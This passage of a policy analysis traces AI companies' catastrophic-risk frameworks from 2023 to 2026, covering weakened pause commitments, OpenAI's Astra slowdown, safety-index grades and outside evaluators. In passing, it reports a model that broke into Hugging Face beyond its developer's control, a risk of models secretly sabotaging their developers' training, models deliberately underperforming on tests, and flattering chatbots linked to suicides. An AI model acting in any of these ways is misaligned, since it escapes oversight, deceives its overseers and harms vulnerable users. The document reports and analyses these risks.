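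The two sides agree more than they seem to. Leicht favours narrow groups that represent young people, workers or artists, and cites Encode as a model. McCoy wants alliances with much the same people. They disagree mainly about whether safety advocates should try to create and lead a broad movement or work alongside groups that already exist.

The 99–1 vote supports both of them on different points. Without public anger, the industry might have won, as McCoy would expect. But the anger was largely spontaneous. Leicht credits Blackburn and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and says the campaign group PauseAI contributed very little by comparison. Senators believed the opposition was genuine partly because no safety organisation had arranged it.

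SB 1047 failed despite its famous supporters, which shows that allies may not be enough to pass a bill. SB 53 passed after experts advised the governor and Wiener softened his demands. That history fits Leicht's preference for expertise and narrow groups, but the drawback is that SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have.

Blackburn's deal comes closest to the outcome Leicht fears, because politicians identified the popular part of the backlash and tried to satisfy it separately. Yet the deal ran into trouble partly because child-safety groups didn't want to give up state laws, which suggests that allies are harder to win over with concessions than he assumes. Their self-interest in keeping those laws may make them more dependable than allies who act out of sympathy, but it also means they could accept a better offer, such as a federal child-safety law that left their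 state laws intact.

Leicht's prediction about credibility has been tested once. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Three months later, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, so the attack didn't stop members of Congress from taking up catastrophic risk. Advocates may still have been refused some meetings because of it, but those refusals are unlikely to become public.

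Forming a coalition is difficult. The labour writer Brian Merchant, quoted in Understanding AI, says Senator Bernie Sanders's talk of existential risk alienated some people on the labour left. A programmer worried about extinction went to a joint protest in London and disliked its general hostility to technology companies. In a North Carolina primary, a super PAC led by an AI safety advocate backed the opponent of the candidate Sanders had endorsed. Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab says climate campaigners could use very different tactics because they agreed on one goal, to slow and reverse warming. People angry about AI have no such shared goal.

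A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban new data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The ban would give residents a halt to construction and safety advocates something to bargain with. The bill has almost no chance of passing in the present Congress.

The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to differing state laws. Many of the new members won campaigns about electricity bills, corruption and children. They could combine audits of advanced models with rules on chatbots and data centres in one bill, or pass only the popular rules and agree in exchange to override the states' catastrophic-risk laws.

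## Company records: catastrophic-risk practice from 2023 to 2026

Whatever Congress passes, AI companies will run most of the tests and build most of the safeguards themselves. Their safety frameworks show how they planned to handle catastrophic risk while complaints about everyday harms multiplied. Since 2023, the leading companies have expanded their frameworks to cover more dangers but have also weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

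### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, set out levels of danger, each with matching safeguards. The company promised to pause if a model reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready. The framework described the lower levels in detail but left the higher ones, where the safeguards would be hardest to build, mostly undefined.

GovAI points out that the first version of the promise already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competition by letting Anthropic loosen its restrictions if any competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

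Anthropic also made smaller changes. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the time allowed between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, it decided that its security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic removed the pause commitment and moved protection against theft by hostile governments from its own promises to its recommendations for the whole industry. It also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks without explaining why, but it kept its existing safeguards.

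The same rewrite added sabotage by Anthropic's own models to the risks it covers. For example, a model with access to sensitive systems might secretly influence how the company trains the next one. Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff use. In April it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews of these reports.

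GovAI's researchers think losing Anthropic's public promise to pause matters less than it seems, because they doubt the company would ever have paused. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But the researchers still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have attracted far more scrutiny than publishing a worrying report does.

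In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for its decision to drop the commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. It adds that this hasn't happened yet, so it dropped the commitment because of a problem it expected. Public anger is not among the reasons it gave.

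Anthropic also complained that safety had won little support in Washington. By then several families had sued chatbot makers, and the scandal over Grok's sexualised images was a month old. If public anger over these harms had led federal politicians to demand more protection against catastrophe, Anthropic either hadn't noticed or chose not to mention it. The company had some reason to play down such pressure, because weak government action was part of its case for the change.

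### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among the dangers it tracked. A very persuasive model could, for example, help someone manipulate an election. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked closely, a danger must also be plausible, measurable and new, and its harm must be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't qualify and that many of the risks from persuasion needed society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will rely instead on its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations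 of misuse.

Critics noticed that OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework entirely. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI didn't even include it in a new list of dangers that need more research. He had considered it one of the best parts of the original framework because other companies' frameworks left it out. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

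OpenAI made this decision nine days before it began rolling out the flattering ChatGPT update, so the scandal did not cause it, but the decision probably affected what the scandal could achieve. OpenAI had placed its research on users' emotional well-being outside the framework, along with persuasion. When people complained about flattery and suicides, the company added tests for emotional reliance to its ordinary safety checks. If OpenAI had still been tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework, some of that work might have helped it measure whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale.

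OpenAI has a reasonable argument for separating everyday harms from catastrophic ones. It says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Like the separate jobs that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, this separation protects work on catastrophe from being diverted by the latest scandal, but it also makes public pressure over everyday harms less likely to improve that work. Anthropic makes a similar division, leaving most non-catastrophic concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

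OpenAI restored manipulation to its published rules in May 2026, this time because of the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers influence campaigns and election interference as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, so the European code is the likelier reason OpenAI added it.

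OpenAI has so far committed to little on manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no danger levels for manipulation, though it has for cyberattacks and weapons. It also thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI put manipulation back into its documents because of a legal duty, but it has not yet promised a test that could stop a launch.

### Wider coverage and weaker promises

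When OpenAI removed persuasion, it added dangers that come from the model itself. It promised to study whether models deliberately underperform on tests or undermine the safeguards around them. It also required protection against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, before its staff could make large-scale use of a model with strong hacking abilities.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI-risk forum, welcomes the new framework's attention to models used inside the company. But it argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI generally doesn't specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work.

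OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

Google DeepMind and Meta changed in similar ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

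| Company | What it added | What it weakened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sabotage by its own models, regular risk reports, outside review | Pause commitment; promises of stronger security for future models |
| OpenAI | Misalignment, internal use, deliberate underperformance on tests | Persuasion; safeguards can now depend on competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Manipulation, misalignment, internal use | Pause commitments in earlier versions |
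| Meta | Loss of control, more detail on how harm could happen | Pause commitment |

The index's reviewers still found large gaps. They couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its top executives' approval. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and the reviewers thought the framework dealt poorly with chemical and biological risks.

Competition is the best-documented reason for the weaker promises. Anthropic cited it directly, OpenAI wrote it into its rules, and Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. The index doesn't give Meta's reasons. The other three companies' explanations don't mention complaints about everyday harms.

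New legal duties and more capable models explain much of the wider coverage. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI said in 2025 that it needed reliable safeguards because it expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon. A company also has little reason to write rules about models sabotaging its work until models do much of that work.

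OpenAI says that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and that its reports on safeguards follow Anthropic's example. The table therefore doesn't show four independent reactions to public pressure.

Public anger may have indirectly affected catastrophic-risk practice through SB 53, which California passed after parents and musicians had helped defeat federal preemption of state AI laws. The law is one reason OpenAI published its governance framework, which sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the framework OpenAI wrote voluntarily, counting incidents that kill more than 50 people. However, OpenAI would have had to write something similar for the European Union anyway.

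### OpenAI slows down

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the strictest rule in its framework for the first time. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

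The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI tightened security and paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a slowdown that the framework required. The partial pause may have complied if the new security controls counted as adequate safeguards, but "halt" suggests a complete stop.

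The slowdown grew over the following days. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. It also began monitoring its most capable models' internal activity during training, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring requires about 20% more computing power.

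OpenAI gave up far more for these measures than for most of its concessions over everyday harms, such as withdrawing the Sky voice. The measures also came after a serious failure. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the break-in and Astra's test results as the two reasons for the new safeguards. Public alarm about the break-in may have added to the pressure. But OpenAI had just lost control of a model and found that its next one might be better at hacking, and those are strong reasons to slow down even if nobody complains.

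OpenAI still planned to release the model after the slowdown. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level and described the safeguards it was preparing for the release. Later that month, it pulled the release of another model, GPT-6.1, after security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). Companies can still delay a dangerous model after weakening their pause commitments, but outsiders now have less basis for predicting when they will.

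### Do companies that handle everyday harms well also prepare for catastrophe?

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, regularly grades AI companies on safety. For its Summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies.

The "current harms" area is close to everyday harm. Its nine indicators include standard tests of whether models give harmful or dishonest answers, protection of users' privacy, and companies' responses to serious incidents. The four indicators for "existential safety" cover a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

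| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F |
| Meta | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Companies with better grades on current harms tend to have better grades on existential safety. The correlation is about 0.75 when grades are converted to points on the US scale (4 for an A, 0 for an F). A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would be none.

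This is only weak evidence for carry-over. With only nine companies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, even if the companies were independent. The measured correlation also depends entirely on the difference between the top three companies and the other six, which all got an F for existential safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got that F despite doing almost as well on current harms as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

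The same panel graded both areas, though not every reviewer graded every area. A reviewer who admires a company's research may judge its other work more generously. Companies that publish more also give reviewers more to reward, since the institute relies mainly on public information and can't check most of what companies say.

Even if the grades are accurate, those for everyday harms and catastrophic risk could correlate without work on one helping the other. A company may do better on both because its leaders care about safety or because it can afford a large safety staff. Anthropic wrote its safety framework ten months after ChatGPT's release, before most of the backlash described here, so its culture is a more likely explanation for its high grades than public anger.

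The grades also don't measure how much pressure each company faced. OpenAI and Google have both faced lawsuits over deaths, and they are among the top three for existential safety. xAI faced one of the biggest scandals of 2026 and got an F in both areas. Five months after the outcry over Grok's images, the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If outcry over everyday harms reliably improved work on catastrophic risk, we would expect to see it at xAI, though five months may be too short.

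Some reviewers' comments suggest that preventing everyday harms and preventing catastrophe can conflict. One argued that suicides linked to chatbots happen partly because alignment is working "too well" and models go along with whatever their users want. If so, training a model to be more obedient could make it easier for its developer to control but more dangerous for someone in distress. Another reviewer thought companies defined dangerous capabilities so narrowly that they overlooked deaths already happening.

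The institute published earlier editions in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all fell. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud kept the same grade, and Mistral was new to the index. OpenAI fell only narrowly from C+ to C, scoring 2.28 when a C+ required 2.3.

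These changes don't show that backlash made companies less safe. In 2026 the institute added two indicators for current harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use, so a company's grade could fall even if its behavior hadn't changed. For the first time, xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, which left the reviewers with less evidence. The grades also came out before OpenAI's slowdown in August.

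### When people complained about catastrophe itself

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies faced strong public criticism over catastrophic risk, including from former staff. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, describes a surge in public attention. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

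David Robinson, a senior safety employee at OpenAI who had led the writing of its safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Both companies then gave outsiders more access. The table lists the steps announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, along with earlier ones.

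| | Anthropic, October 15 | OpenAI, mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Six METR staff, with access like an employee's | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Earlier steps | February: promised outside review of some risk reports. September: pledged wider access | June: METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. September: Altman promised access |

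Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because bank examiners work for regulators that can punish a bank, while METR can only report what it finds. The METR staff will still see much more than someone who tests only a finished model.

Anthropic had planned some kind of outside review long before Coxon resigned. When it rewrote its framework in February, it said it was already running trials with outside reviewers. But it had promised only to let them review certain reports, and giving six people the same access as an employee goes much further. Coxon's resignation may have led Anthropic to offer more or to offer it sooner.

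Several other events could have had the same effect. The Hugging Face break-in had shown what outside examiners might catch, and the Illinois audit law and the White House accord both pushed the companies towards outside audits. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gives a company a reason to show investors that it has its risks under control, although being listed will also increase the pressure to grow.

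OpenAI's programme is even harder to attribute to public complaint, given the accord and Altman's wish to match Anthropic. If Coxon's resignation influenced Anthropic, it may have influenced OpenAI too, but only through Anthropic. Competition would then have pushed OpenAI to do more, whereas it gave companies a reason to promise less when they made pause commitments.

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the abandoned pause commitment. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl signed it, and the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. Both companies had already announced their new access for outsiders, so the statement can't have caused either decision. Anthropic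 has not announced a return to its pause commitment, but less than three weeks have passed.

The sequence fits the idea that companies mostly change what people complain about. The companies restricted images after complaints about images, and added age checks after complaints about children. After complaints about catastrophe, they let in outside examiners who could look for catastrophic risks. But this comparison covers only two companies over three months, and each had other reasons to act.

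It also fits Pi and colleagues' finding that the size of the concession matters. Anthropic gives up some time and secrecy when it lets examiners in, but it could lose its position in the industry if it paused. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise treats slowing development as a job for the leading companies acting together, with help from governments. The Future of Life Institute found that the slowdowns companies had earlier called for would take effect only if many developers, including some in China, stopped at the same time. None of those companies had offered to stop first or specified what would trigger a pause.
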